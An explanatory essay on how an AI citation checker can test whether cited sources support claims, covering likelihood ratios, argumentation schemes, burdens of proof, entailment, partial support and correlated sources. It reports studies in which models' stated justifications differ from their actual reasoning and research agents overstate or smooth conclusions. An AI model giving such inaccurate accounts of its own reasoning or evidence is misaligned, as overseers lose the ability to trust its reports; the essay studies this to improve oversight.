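A likelihood ratio compares the claim with an alternative, so choosing a different alternative can change the ratio greatly. An English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. The deaths were equally certain whether she had killed the boys or they had died of natural causes, so the deaths alone have a ratio of 1 between those two hypotheses. Only further evidence, such as signs of disease or bruising, could favor one over the other.

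This lets a writer make evidence look stronger by choosing an implausible alternative. Porter and Jick's letter is strong evidence against the alternative that most people become addicted after a single dose of an opioid, but hardly anyone believes that, and disproving it does little to support the claim about long-term use. The alternative should be the most plausible way the claim could be false. Even a high ratio against one alternative does not make a claim probable, because a third possibility may be better than both.

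Often nobody has studied how likely a finding would be if the claim were false. In *Activity level reporting in US courts*, Hunt (2025) examines forensic testimony about how much more probable the expert's findings are on the prosecution's account of events than on the defense's. Hunt finds that evidence about the defense's account will often be inadequate or missing, and concludes that American courts could admit such testimony in only a small number of cases, partly because it would not "fit" the facts as the law on experts requires. Citation checkers face the same problem, because it is easy to imagine what a study would find if a claim were true, but much harder to know how often similar studies report the same thing when the claim is false.

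The ratio also depends on what else the reader knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a husband with a history of beating his wife. That history has little bearing on whether he caused her death if she died after falling down an escalator while out shopping, but a great deal if she died of injuries at home and he says she fell down the stairs. For this reason, some scholars measure probative value by the change in the probability of the claim, P(H | E) − P(H), instead of by the ratio alone. For a reader who starts at 50%, the letter would add about one percentage point and the follow-up study about 39.

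The numbers can also be hard to choose or find. Blood types have known frequencies, but someone still has to decide whether to use those of the country, the town, or the prison where the crime took place. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. For opioids, a checker would have to choose between all outpatients, those with back pain, and those with a history of addiction, and each choice could give a different answer. For most claims, no frequencies exist. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that scholars had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials. Lempert found Tribe's arguments about jurors' decisions convincing, and offered the formula only as an aid to thinking about the rules.

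Rough values are often enough for that. Suppose the letter's two probabilities could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.99 and from 0.80 to 0.95. A reader who started at 50% would end up between about 49% and 55%, so the letter barely matters whichever values are right. For the follow-up study, ranges of 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.3 would take the same reader to between about 67% and 95%, so the study is still much stronger evidence than the letter. But when the numbers are guesses, a model that prints "likelihood ratio: 8" gives the overseer something that looks like a measurement. Phrases such as "about as likely either way" or "much likelier if the claim is true" are more honest.

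### Comparing explanations instead

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two of the law professors in the email exchange, think the ratio misdescribes how people reason about evidence. In Allen's example, a witness saw a man driving to a small town shortly before a murder there. The prosecution says he was going to commit the murder, and the defense says he was going to visit his mother. The drive is equally likely under both accounts, so the ratio is 1 and, by that measure, the testimony is irrelevant. But Allen says every judge in the country would admit it.

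Allen and Pardo propose that judges and juries compare explanations. A fact is relevant if it is part of one side's explanation of events or gives a reason to believe that explanation, even if the other side's explanation also includes it. Its probative value depends on how well each explanation accounts for it. Suppose that a man on trial for killing his wife had been having an affair. The jury has to consider how strongly the affair supports the prosecution's story that he wanted to marry his mistress, and how well it fits the defense's story that the couple tolerated affairs and were happy together. Statistics on affairs and murders cannot settle the affair's probative value.

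David Kaye, who defends the probabilistic account, replied that Allen had compared the wrong hypotheses. If the jury needs to know whether the man was in town, the testimony has a high likelihood ratio, because a witness is much more likely to see him driving there if he went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes this answer by treating evidence as relevant if it changes the probability of any smaller hypothesis that matters to the case. Kaye accepted that once the defense concedes that the man was in town, the drive no longer favors either side. Courts might still hear about it, because they also admit evidence that fills out a story or helps a jury understand other evidence. No probabilist had denied this.

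Allen still objected that, under Kaye's theory, the same testimony could be relevant until the defense spoke, then irrelevant, then relevant again. To avoid this, Bruce Hay suggested that the judge need only ask whether a reasonable juror might give the evidence a likelihood ratio other than 1. Pardo answered that some facts are relevant even though no reasonable juror would think they favor either side, such as an undisputed fight when the only question is who started it.

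The two camps are closer than this suggests. Allen called the likelihood ratio a powerful aid to understanding inference and admitted that explanatory theories have problems too. Kaye agreed that the ratio is only the tip of an "iceberg of thought". For citations, much of the dispute disappears once each source has a label. A fact that every plausible account includes, like the undisputed fight, can be useful background, but a writer should not count it as support for one account over another. Allen and Pardo's approach is most helpful before anyone estimates a ratio. Porter and Jick may have found only four cases because opioids seldom cause addiction, because most patients took them briefly, or because hospital staff seldom recorded addiction. A checker that doesn't think of the last two explanations can't see that the letter would be about as likely if the claim about outpatients were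 false.

### Better questions than "is it on the same topic?"

Samuel Gross, another participant in the exchange, teaches law students to ask of any fact "how likely would this fact be if reality were the opposite" of what its proponent claims. A model that checks citations can begin there. For each claim and passage, it should answer these questions in writing:

1. What is the most plausible way in which the claim could be false? For the claim about outpatients, it is that many people become addicted after months or years of use at home.
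2. Would the passage be about as likely in that case? If so, the source gives little or no support, however closely its subject matches. Porter and Jick's letter fails here.
3. What else could explain what the passage reports? Short treatment and poor records would both explain a low count.
4. Which further facts must hold for the passage to bear on the claim, and does the report cite anything for them? If the missing fact could reverse the direction of the evidence, as in the case of drugs A and B, the model should not count the source as support until someone has established that fact.
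5. How far should the passage move a reader who doubts the claim? "Hardly at all", "somewhat" and "a great deal" are adequate answers, provided that the model gives its reason.

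## Questioning the step from source to claim

A checker who finds that a source gives a claim little support still has to work out why. The fault often lies in an assumption that the writer never stated. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the assumption that connects evidence to a claim a warrant. In his best-known example, someone argues that a man named Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI systems reason, use this example to explain Toulmin's six parts of an argument. The same parts fit Porter and Jick's letter when a writer cites it for a claim about long-term treatment:

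| Part | Harry | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds (the evidence) | Harry was born in Bermuda | Hospital files on 11,882 patients who received narcotics showed four cases of addiction among those with no history of it |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Addiction is rare in outpatients who take opioids for years |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Outpatients who take opioids for years generally run no greater risk of addiction than hospital patients |
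| Backing (support for the warrant) | The nationality laws | None |
| Qualifier (how sure the speaker is) | "Presumably" | Often missing |
| Rebuttal (what would defeat the claim) | Both of Harry's parents were foreigners | The risk of addiction grows with the length of treatment |

Writers usually give only the grounds and the claim. Once a checker writes out the warrant for the letter, few readers would accept it without further evidence. But a generous checker could justify almost any citation by inventing a convenient assumption. Under Chang and Chang's procedure, the checker first asks the writer for the warrant, if possible. Otherwise, the checker adds the smallest assumption that would connect the evidence to the claim and marks it as the checker's own. If no plausible assumption would connect them, the step fails.

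### Argument from expert opinion

The same kinds of warrant recur in very different arguments. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno described about sixty patterns in their 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes*. They define schemes as "stereotypical patterns of inference that capture common types of defeasible arguments" (quoted in Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*), meaning arguments that are plausible but open to rebuttal. Each scheme comes with critical questions, each testing one weak point. Walton and Godden (2005) point out in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* that logicians used to dismiss many of these patterns as fallacies, though they often give a conclusion provisional support, as when someone trusts a doctor.

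The scheme that citations most obviously use is argument from expert opinion. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, set out Walton's version, which in slightly simpler words is:

- Premise: E is an expert in the field to which statement A belongs.
- Premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

Suppose a report claims that long-term opioid treatment seldom causes addiction, and cites an interview with a pain specialist. Walton's six critical questions apply as follows:

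1. **Expertise.** How credible is E as an expert? The specialist's training, posts and publications all bear on this.
2. **Field.** Is E an expert in the field of this particular claim? An anesthetist may know a great deal about opioids during surgery and little about people who take them for years.
3. **Opinion.** Does what E said imply A? The specialist may have said only that addiction is rare after operations.
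4. **Trustworthiness.** Is E reliable? The specialist may earn fees from a manufacturer.
5. **Consistency.** Does A agree with what other experts say?
6. **Backup evidence.** Does evidence support A? The specialist may be relying on Porter and Jick's letter.

Bias comes under trustworthiness, and the likelihood ratio shows why it matters even when nobody is lying. A company that sells an opioid will probably say that addiction is rare whether or not it is, so the statement changes the probability very little. If the same company admitted that addiction was common, that would be strong evidence, because the company would be unlikely to say so if it weren't true. A source with a financial interest can still be useful. If the company publishes a study with full methods and data, readers can judge the study directly and depend less on the company's word.

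The consistency question can mislead when experts repeat one another. Pseudoaddiction would have passed it, since few writers questioned the idea in print, but would have failed the backup evidence question. So a checker should count only the experts who examined a claim themselves.

Courts set further conditions for the reliability of expert witnesses, but a research agent can answer most of Walton's questions with a short search. It needs to find the expert's exact words, their record in the field, any declared conflicts of interest, and the evidence behind the opinion.

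### Four other common steps

Many citations rely on data and not on anyone's opinion, so they need other schemes. These four are among the most common:

| Scheme | The step | Questions most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample to population | Something is true of a sample, so it is true of the population. | Does the sample resemble the population in whatever affects the result? Is it large enough? |
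| Correlation to cause | Two things vary together, so one causes the other. | Could a third factor cause both? Could the supposed effect be the cause? Is the correlation real, or an accident of the data? |
| Analogy | Two cases are similar, so what is true of one is true of the other. | Are they similar in the respects that matter? Does another similar case point the other way? |
| Sign | One thing usually indicates another, so where the first is present, the second is too. | How reliably does the sign indicate it? What else could explain the sign? |

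Leung and colleagues inferred cause from correlation when they linked citations of the letter to the opioid crisis. But the marketing of OxyContin could have increased both the citations and the addiction, and authors had more reason to write about addiction once more people were taking opioids. Chang and Chang suggest an easy way to catch the most obvious cases, which is to look for passages that report an association and then recommend an action because of it.

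*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates argument by analogy with someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, came to no harm, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. The conclusion depends on whether the weather, the time outdoors and the two people's skin are similar. Other similarities, such as both people being on holiday, don't support the conclusion.

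An argument from sign is easy to overlook when the sign is an absence, as when a researcher finds no mention of addiction in a patient's file and concludes that the patient did not become addicted.

### Where the letter fails

A writer who cites Porter and Jick's letter for a claim about outpatients relies mainly on generalizing from a sample of hospital patients. The sample is large, at nearly 12,000 patients, which may be part of why so many authors found the letter convincing. But it does not resemble the population in the claim, because hospital patients and long-term users differ in how long they are treated, which may well affect the risk of addiction.

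The letter also relies on argument from sign, because Porter and Jick inferred from hospital records that few patients had become addicted. Better records would strengthen that inference, but the patients would still differ from long-term users.

Suppose a writer instead treats the letter as expert opinion, writing, for example, that "researchers at a drug surveillance program have concluded that long-term treatment seldom causes addiction". Porter and Jick might meet the tests of expertise and field. They don't meet the test of opinion, because their conclusion was about medical patients with no history of addiction and they never mentioned long-term treatment. With either scheme, the checker finds the same gap and can fix it by narrowing the claim to the patients Porter and Jick studied.

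### Who has to answer

Suppose a checker asks whether the pain specialist is biased, and the research agent that cited the specialist has no answer. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what happens next. Under the shifting burden theory, the question alone defeats the argument until the agent gives a satisfactory answer. Under the backup evidence theory, the question does not count against the argument until the checker offers some evidence of bias.

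Walton and Godden combine the two. In their view, a question suspends the argument, but a brief answer can restore it, and then the asker has to show that the answer is inadequate. In their example, someone who has chosen a way to reach a goal is asked whether there are alternatives. It is enough to reply, "I can't think of any. Can you?" To take the matter further, the asker has to name an alternative. They therefore distinguish a weak use of a question, which probes the argument, from a strong use, which implies an objection. Someone who asks "Isn't this expert in the industry's pay?" in the strong sense has made an allegation and has to support it.

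Gordon and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model and a program to run it, which they named after the Greek skeptic Carneades. The model has three types of premise. In their example of a murder trial in California, the prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of malice, so these are ordinary premises. The validity of the murder statute is an assumption, because nobody has to prove it unless someone challenges it. Self-defense is an exception, which matters only if there is evidence for it.

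| Type | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if evidence supports it | Holds only if evidence supports it |
| Assumption | Holds without evidence | Holds only if evidence supports it |
| Exception | Defeats the argument only if evidence supports it | Defeats the argument only if evidence supports it |

The proof standard determines how much evidence is enough. The weakest standard in the model requires one sound argument in favor of the claim. A stricter one requires an argument in favor that outranks every sound argument against, and the strictest allows no sound argument against.

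For arguments from expert opinion, Gordon and colleagues use two ordinary premises, that a person E is an expert in the field and that E asserted the claim A. They treat E's credibility and the existence of evidence for A as assumptions, which a question is enough to put in doubt. They treat E's unreliability and disagreement among experts as exceptions, which the asker needs grounds to raise. They place the burden of proof on whoever has better access to the evidence. It is easier to find one instance of unreliable behavior than to prove that there has never been any.

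An AI checker should keep this principle but apply it more strictly to decisive citations. An assumption that holds until someone questions it is safe only if someone is likely to question it. Under Dutch civil procedure, as Gordon and colleagues explain, the court must accept a factual claim that the other party leaves unchallenged. That is reasonable because the other party has something to lose. The overseer of a research agent may never open the source, so their silence doesn't show that they accept the assumption. For decisive citations, the checker should therefore treat assumptions as ordinary premises and require the agent to show, without being asked, what evidence the expert had or why a sample resembles the population in the claim. The agent should also point to a supporting passage, since a language model can write "as far as I know, the groups are similar" about any two groups.

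The checker should have to give grounds for any exception it raises. Otherwise it could suspend every citation in a report by asking whether each source's author might be biased. But a model can search quickly, so it should look for conflicts of interest and contrary findings before it drops the matter. The agent should disclose any contrary studies it found during its own research, since it has better access to that evidence than the checker.

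### How well models ask and answer

A checker that works this way has to think of good questions, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a benchmark to measure how well language models do so. They collected 220 passages from American presidential debates, the BBC program *Moral Maze* and online discussions, with nearly 5,000 questions about them. Some questions came from Walton's templates and others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labeled 61% of the questions useful, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the passage, and the rest unhelpful or invalid.

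Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Each new question received the label of the human-labeled question it matched. Averaged over three matching methods, about 57% of the questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, were useful, compared with 42% for the worst, a small DeepSeek model. These figures are probably a little low, because a question that matched nothing counted as not useful. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

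The models were much worse at recognizing a useful question. When they labeled questions directly, without human-labeled examples to match, their agreement with people never rose above a kappa of 0.1, which is barely better than chance. Claude's questions were also repetitive, and many followed the template "What evidence supports the claim that...?" For a claim that cites Porter and Jick, the answer is "Porter and Jick's letter", which doesn't help the checker judge whether the letter supports the claim.

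Thirteen teams submitted systems to a competition on the same data. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners scored 67.6 out of 100, against 52.9 for the better of two simple baselines. Three of the top four teams gave their models information about argumentation schemes. This tended to make the questions more useful but less varied, and two other teams dropped the information because it helped too little. Some systems also misread who was arguing for what and wrote questions that supported the speaker. A citation checker could make the same mistake by challenging a claim that the writer reports in order to reject it.

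The winning entry, by Favero and colleagues, used GPT-4o to write eight questions, half of them with the schemes provided, and again to choose the best three. In earlier tests with small models, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful without schemes, 56.5% with them, and 62.4% when both kinds were pooled. The test covered only 79 passages, or 237 chosen questions, so a gap of five points could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, 59.3% of the questions chosen by the model were useful, compared with 55.9% for random choice and 93.5% for a perfect chooser. Useful questions were nearly always available, but the model often failed to choose them. A citation checker can avoid part of this problem by starting from a fixed list of questions for each scheme.

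Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, studied how well models answer such questions. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each argument and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model that had made the argument then answered them. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether the answers were believable, were relevant, and gave sufficient reason for the conclusion. They scored each answer separately and then the whole defense.

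In 18.2% of the 6,778 scored defenses, the model failed at least one of these criteria. Usually the answers were on topic but did not give enough reason for the conclusion. Every model failed on relevance less than 0.5% of the time. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, produced about two-thirds of the failures, though some of Llama's came from a formatting problem. The weakest defenses were about as long as the strongest but contained more words like "may" and "perhaps". A model judge that rewards relevant, detailed answers would therefore have passed most of the bad ones.

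The two judges agreed on whether the model had failed in 89.6% of the defenses, and people settled the rest. But Claude's own answers were among those it judged, and the dilemmas, unlike citations, had no correct solutions to check the scores against. Henselmans and colleagues also found that models under questioning usually qualified their position instead of abandoning it, and the scoring could not separate justified qualifications from evasive ones. With citations, a qualification can be exactly right, as when an agent admits that a letter concerns only hospital patients. The checker should accept that qualification and then make sure that the agent also changes the sentence in the report.

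In at least 20% of dilemmas, each model whose reasoning the researchers could examine also used a different scheme in its justification for the reader than in its reasoning before the verdict. Some of these differences may come from inconsistent labeling by the one model that identified the schemes. Still, an agent's explanation for citing a source may not be its actual reason, so a checker should test the explanation against the passage.

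### Keeping the answers

An overseer can use a checker's questions only if someone records them together with the answers. TRACE, Chang and Chang's format for such records, has fields for the claim, the scheme, the premises and warrants, the evidence, the credibility of sources, the objections, the verdict, any missing evidence, and a suggested repair. It also labels each part of the argument as stated (the writer supplied it), elicited (the writer supplied it when asked), reconstructed (the checker filled it in), absent, or contradicted. The share of reconstructed parts, weighted by importance, shows how much help the argument needed.

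A record for Porter and Jick's letter might list "sample to population" as the scheme and mark the warrant about hospital patients and outpatients as reconstructed. The objection would be that the letter has no data on long-term use. The checker would enter a study that follows outpatients for several years as the missing evidence, and a narrower claim as the repair. Nobody can overwrite the record, but they can add a revision. An AI system that follows the rules may not store a conclusion or act on a plan without a record that includes a verdict.

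TRACE is a proposal, and Chang and Chang report no test of whether such records improve decisions. They concede that language models would fill in many of the fields, with all their usual faults, but argue that a separate, labeled entry is easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning. That seems right for the warrant, which a reader can accept or reject in a few seconds. It is less convincing for a field such as source credibility, where a model could state a guess confidently.

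### Overlapping schemes and endless questions

One citation can fit several schemes. An argument based on a drug trial generalizes from a sample to a population and infers a cause from a correlation, and a writer who summarizes the trial as "researchers found" also appeals to expert opinion. Hernández (2023) argues in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes* that tying critical questions to schemes harms research on arguments. A checker doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can ask the questions of every scheme that plausibly fits and drop the duplicates. Where a question has a proper statistical test, Chang and Chang use the test to answer it.

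Disagreement between annotators is a more serious problem for anyone who wants consistent scores. Even after three rounds of work on the instructions, Calvo Figueras and Agerri's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.54 on whether a question was useful. That figure doesn't measure agreement on the choice of scheme, and Henselmans and colleagues have no such measure either because they left the choice to a single model. They did find that insufficient reasons were the main failure under every scheme, which suggests that choosing the wrong scheme does limited harm, provided that the checker also tests directly whether the source gives enough reason for the claim. A checker should report which question a citation failed, since two people who disagree about the name of a scheme may still agree that hospital patients are not outpatients.

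A determined asker can also keep going forever, because every answer can be questioned in turn. Walton and Godden accept that new information may always defeat a defeasible argument, so its evaluation can close only relative to the information available at the time. In their view, questioning stops when someone fails to meet a burden of proof. If the arguer can't answer, the argument fails. If the arguer has answered and the asker has no evidence that the answer is inadequate, the conclusion stands for now.

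An AI checker can follow the same rule. It asks each question on the list once, beginning with the decisive citations, and asks a follow-up only if it has found something that casts doubt on the answer. The follow-up states what the checker found, such as "The paper's table shows that most patients received a single dose," rather than just asking "Are you sure?" The agent has to address the finding before the citation is accepted.

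## Matching the strength of the claim to the evidence

When a critical question exposes a weak step, the writer can often keep the source and change the claim. How much to change it depends on how much of the claim the source supports. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) uses the common three-way scale. A citation gives full support if it supports every detail of the statement, partial support if it supports some aspects but contradicts or doesn't address others, and no support if it supports none of the content.

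The label "partial" covers two problems. A passage may support one part of a claim and contain nothing on another, so the writer needs to find a second source or cut the unsupported part. Or it may support only a weaker or narrower version of the whole claim, so the writer needs to reword the claim to match. If a checker records only "partial", the writer has to guess which change to make.

Researchers also define levels of support differently. In *SemanticCite* (2025), support is partial if the source contains the core claim but the writer has dropped important qualifications. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) lets a judge choose "fully supported" when the snippet supports "most information" in the statement. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts an overstated claim as partly supported, and its reported support rate includes both partial and full support. Suppose a writer cites Porter and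 Jick's letter for "addiction is rare in people who take opioids for years". A strict judge would find no support, because the letter doesn't cover such people. A judge using *SemanticCite*'s definition could call the hospital setting a missing qualification and choose "partial", which *InsightRAG* would include in its support rate. A report that "90% of claims are supported" therefore means little unless it defines "supported".

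### Entailment and the "according to" test

The usual test of support is textual entailment. A passage entails a claim if someone who reads the passage in the ordinary way and accepts it would conclude that the claim is true. Models built for this task classify each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the passage neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

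In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned a similar idea into a standard for human raters called "attributable to identified sources". The rater first reads the statement without the source and decides whether its meaning is clear. For example, if an AI system writes "he was 25 years old", the rater uses the conversation to work out that this means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The rater then reads the source and asks whether it would be accurate to put "according to the source" in front of the full statement. Every part of the statement has to pass, so missing important context or one slightly altered detail is enough to fail it.

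It is accurate to write "According to Porter and Jick, addiction rarely develops in medical patients with no history of it", but not "According to Porter and Jick, addiction is rare in people who take opioids for years". On four sets of AI-written text, pairs of trained raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time. Two of the researchers also rated 100 examples and tended to be stricter than the trained raters. In one disputed case, the raters accepted a passage as support for a statement about John Mayer, although the passage called the founder of a charity only "mayer".

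The test covers only what a source states. A claim that an opioid is safe would pass if it cited a leaflet from the drug's manufacturer that says so. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures, so a checker also needs the likelihood ratio.

Even as a test of wording, entailment is least reliable in a few recurring situations:

- **Numbers.** A source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater must know that these three films make up the trilogy. Dividing Porter and Jick's four addictions by 11,882 patients is just as easy, but the 11,882 may include people with a history of addiction.
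- **Scope.** The raters' guidelines in *MedCite* (2025) suggest "partially supported" when a source discusses a class of treatments and the claim names one of them. Whether the inference works depends on whether the finding holds for every member of the class or only on average. Porter and Jick's letter has the opposite problem, since the source covers one group and the claim covers a larger one.
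- **Causal wording.** Citations of the letter rose after OxyContin came on the market. "OxyContin's arrival raised citations of the letter" uses almost the same words but adds a cause.
- **Hedges.** "Addiction is rare" entails "addiction may be rare", but not the reverse. A model that mostly compares vocabulary will treat the two directions alike.
- **Background knowledge.** A rater who allows no outside knowledge will reject sound inferences, and one who allows any will let in their own beliefs. The remedy is to write the missing fact or calculation beside the passage, as with an unstated warrant, so that a reader can reject it.

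### Why partial support is hard to label

In 2024, automatic tests were much better at telling full support from no support than at telling either from partial support. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines, which people had labeled as full support (6,616), partial support (1,445) or no support (4,620). They measured how often each test gave the better-supported of two citations the higher score, so guessing would score 50%. The best entailment model reached 92.6% for full against no support, 82.3% for full against partial and 73.9% for partial against none. GPT-3.5 barely beat guessing on any of these comparisons. In one difficult case, a statement listing wrist splints, anti-inflammatory drugs and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome cited a passage reporting that doctors can often relieve the condition without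 surgery. People labeled the pair "no support", but the entailment model gave it a middling score because the texts were so similar.

Those models are now old, and the label is easier to apply than the results suggest. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training sorted 148 short legal claims into supported, partial, unsupported and miscited, and agreed on 88.5% of them. Unclear claims are harder to judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers and a model judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and that the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. Agreement rose to 75% after excluding claims from one system whose writing was hard to interpret.

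Partial support is also common. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, and nearly all of these quotations gave at least partial support, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning 12 weeks.

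The researchers sorted the shortfalls into four kinds. Across all 14 models, 2,725 of the 3,145 shortfalls (87%) were unsupported additions like the 12 weeks. Another 293 inflated the strength of a recommendation, 115 widened the group of patients, and 12 turned an association into a cause. Guidelines consist largely of recommendations, so causal overstatement may well be more frequent when models cite research papers. When a model searched the guideline sections again for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims were sound, but its quotations were too short, so a checker should look for more evidence before asking a writer to weaken a claim.

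A citation that supports only part of a sentence can mislead readers until someone finds evidence for the rest. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that contrasts a network hub, which repeats everything it receives, with a more intelligent switch. The cited source covers only the hub, but a reader who sees the citation at the end may trust the whole sentence.

### Several sources for one claim

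Sometimes no single passage is enough to support a claim. If one page gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date, only the two together support the claim that he was 25 when it came out. A checker that rates each citation alone will mark down both. The raters in *Where did you get that?* (2025) judge three passages as a group, and answer separately whether the group contains anything that refutes the statement. A good test, used by the annotators in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), is whether the claim would have to be true if all the selected sentences were true. This test also catches cases where the sources cover every word of a claim but don't support the claim itself. In the 2024 data from AI search engines, only about 2% of statements needed several citations for full support, though conclusions that draw on many papers presumably need them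 more often.

More often, several sources appear to support the same claim separately, and their combined weight depends on where they got their information. Suppose five sources each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and a reader starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely, or odds of 1:1. If five teams studied different patients and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, which raises the odds to 32:1, or a probability of about 97%. If four of the sources just repeat the first, the combined ratio stays at 2 and the probability rises only to about 67%.

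Many real cases lie in between, such as five studies by one team using the same faulty questionnaire. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Applied to five agreeing sources with a ratio of 2 each, it gives:

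| Correlation between errors | Worth in independent sources | Combined ratio | Reader who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 32 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 2 | 67% |

However many sources a writer adds, together they are worth at most 1/ρ independent sources, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth less than two independent ones.

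Counting each source once is right only when its reports are copies, because otherwise each report can add some evidence of its own. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how closely the errors within a source were related. When those errors were independent, an instruction to count only the first report from each source made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, because both models followed it perfectly and discarded good evidence.

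Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Their copy detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. They also tested whether copies persuade models, using false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three, a difference that was not statistically significant. It accepted none when a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story. These models are old or small, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetition.

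Research papers that report the same trial are not independent evidence, and a model may fail to account for this even when it can tell the trials apart. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, showed GPT-5.5 a paper on a trial, a later paper on the same trial and a paper on a separate trial. For each of three medical claims, the model identified the separate trial in all ten attempts. Yet when asked to combine the evidence, it counted the later paper on the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts per claim. On two further claims, supplying trial identifiers and telling the model to group papers by trial cut this error from four in five attempts to none. Five claims is a small sample, but the remedy is easy to apply. A research agent should record the trial, dataset or original report behind each source and count those instead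 of the sources. A second paper on the same patients can still add new information, such as results from a longer follow-up.

Contrary evidence needs a separate check, because many scoring methods pass a claim if any document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with each document separately and reports the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. On 100 questions with contradictory search results, these were 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, and 50% after the researchers asked for balance. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so the method may not penalize a sentence that fairly describes both sides. But it doesn't weigh documents by quality, so a blog post counts as much as a careful trial. It also can't find contrary studies that nobody retrieved, so the checker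 has to run its own search for them.

### How research agents smooth over the evidence

An agent can cite real documents that each support part of a conclusion and still state that conclusion too decisively. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of the claim, and the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

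To measure it, a language model first extracts a report's main conclusions together with their hedges and conditions. A "support agent" then reads every document the report cites and collects evidence for each conclusion. A "skeptic agent" reads the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The skeptic also collects evidence for limitations that the claim already admits, and successes of rival approaches, which give context for the claim's scope. Another step groups the findings by topic, which puts evidence on the same point side by side. Finally GPT-5, as judge, gives a score from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make the claim faithful. The examples here apply the scale to Porter and Jick's letter:

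| Score | Smallest sufficient change | Example of a claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Porter and Jick found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among hospital patients with no history of it" |
| 2 | Add a caveat | "Porter and Jick found four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients given narcotics" (the four had no history of addiction) |
| 3 | Revise an important part | "Addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics" (only medical patients with no history of addiction) |
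| 4 | Recast the conclusion | "Addiction is rare, whether patients take narcotics in hospital or at home" (half of this has no support) |
| 5 | Replace it | "Addiction is rare in people who take opioids for years" |

The example for a score of 3 is almost word for word the letter's own title.

The researchers tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. They regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The ranges run from each system's best benchmark to its worst:

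| System | Mean score | Claims at 3 or above | Claims at 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
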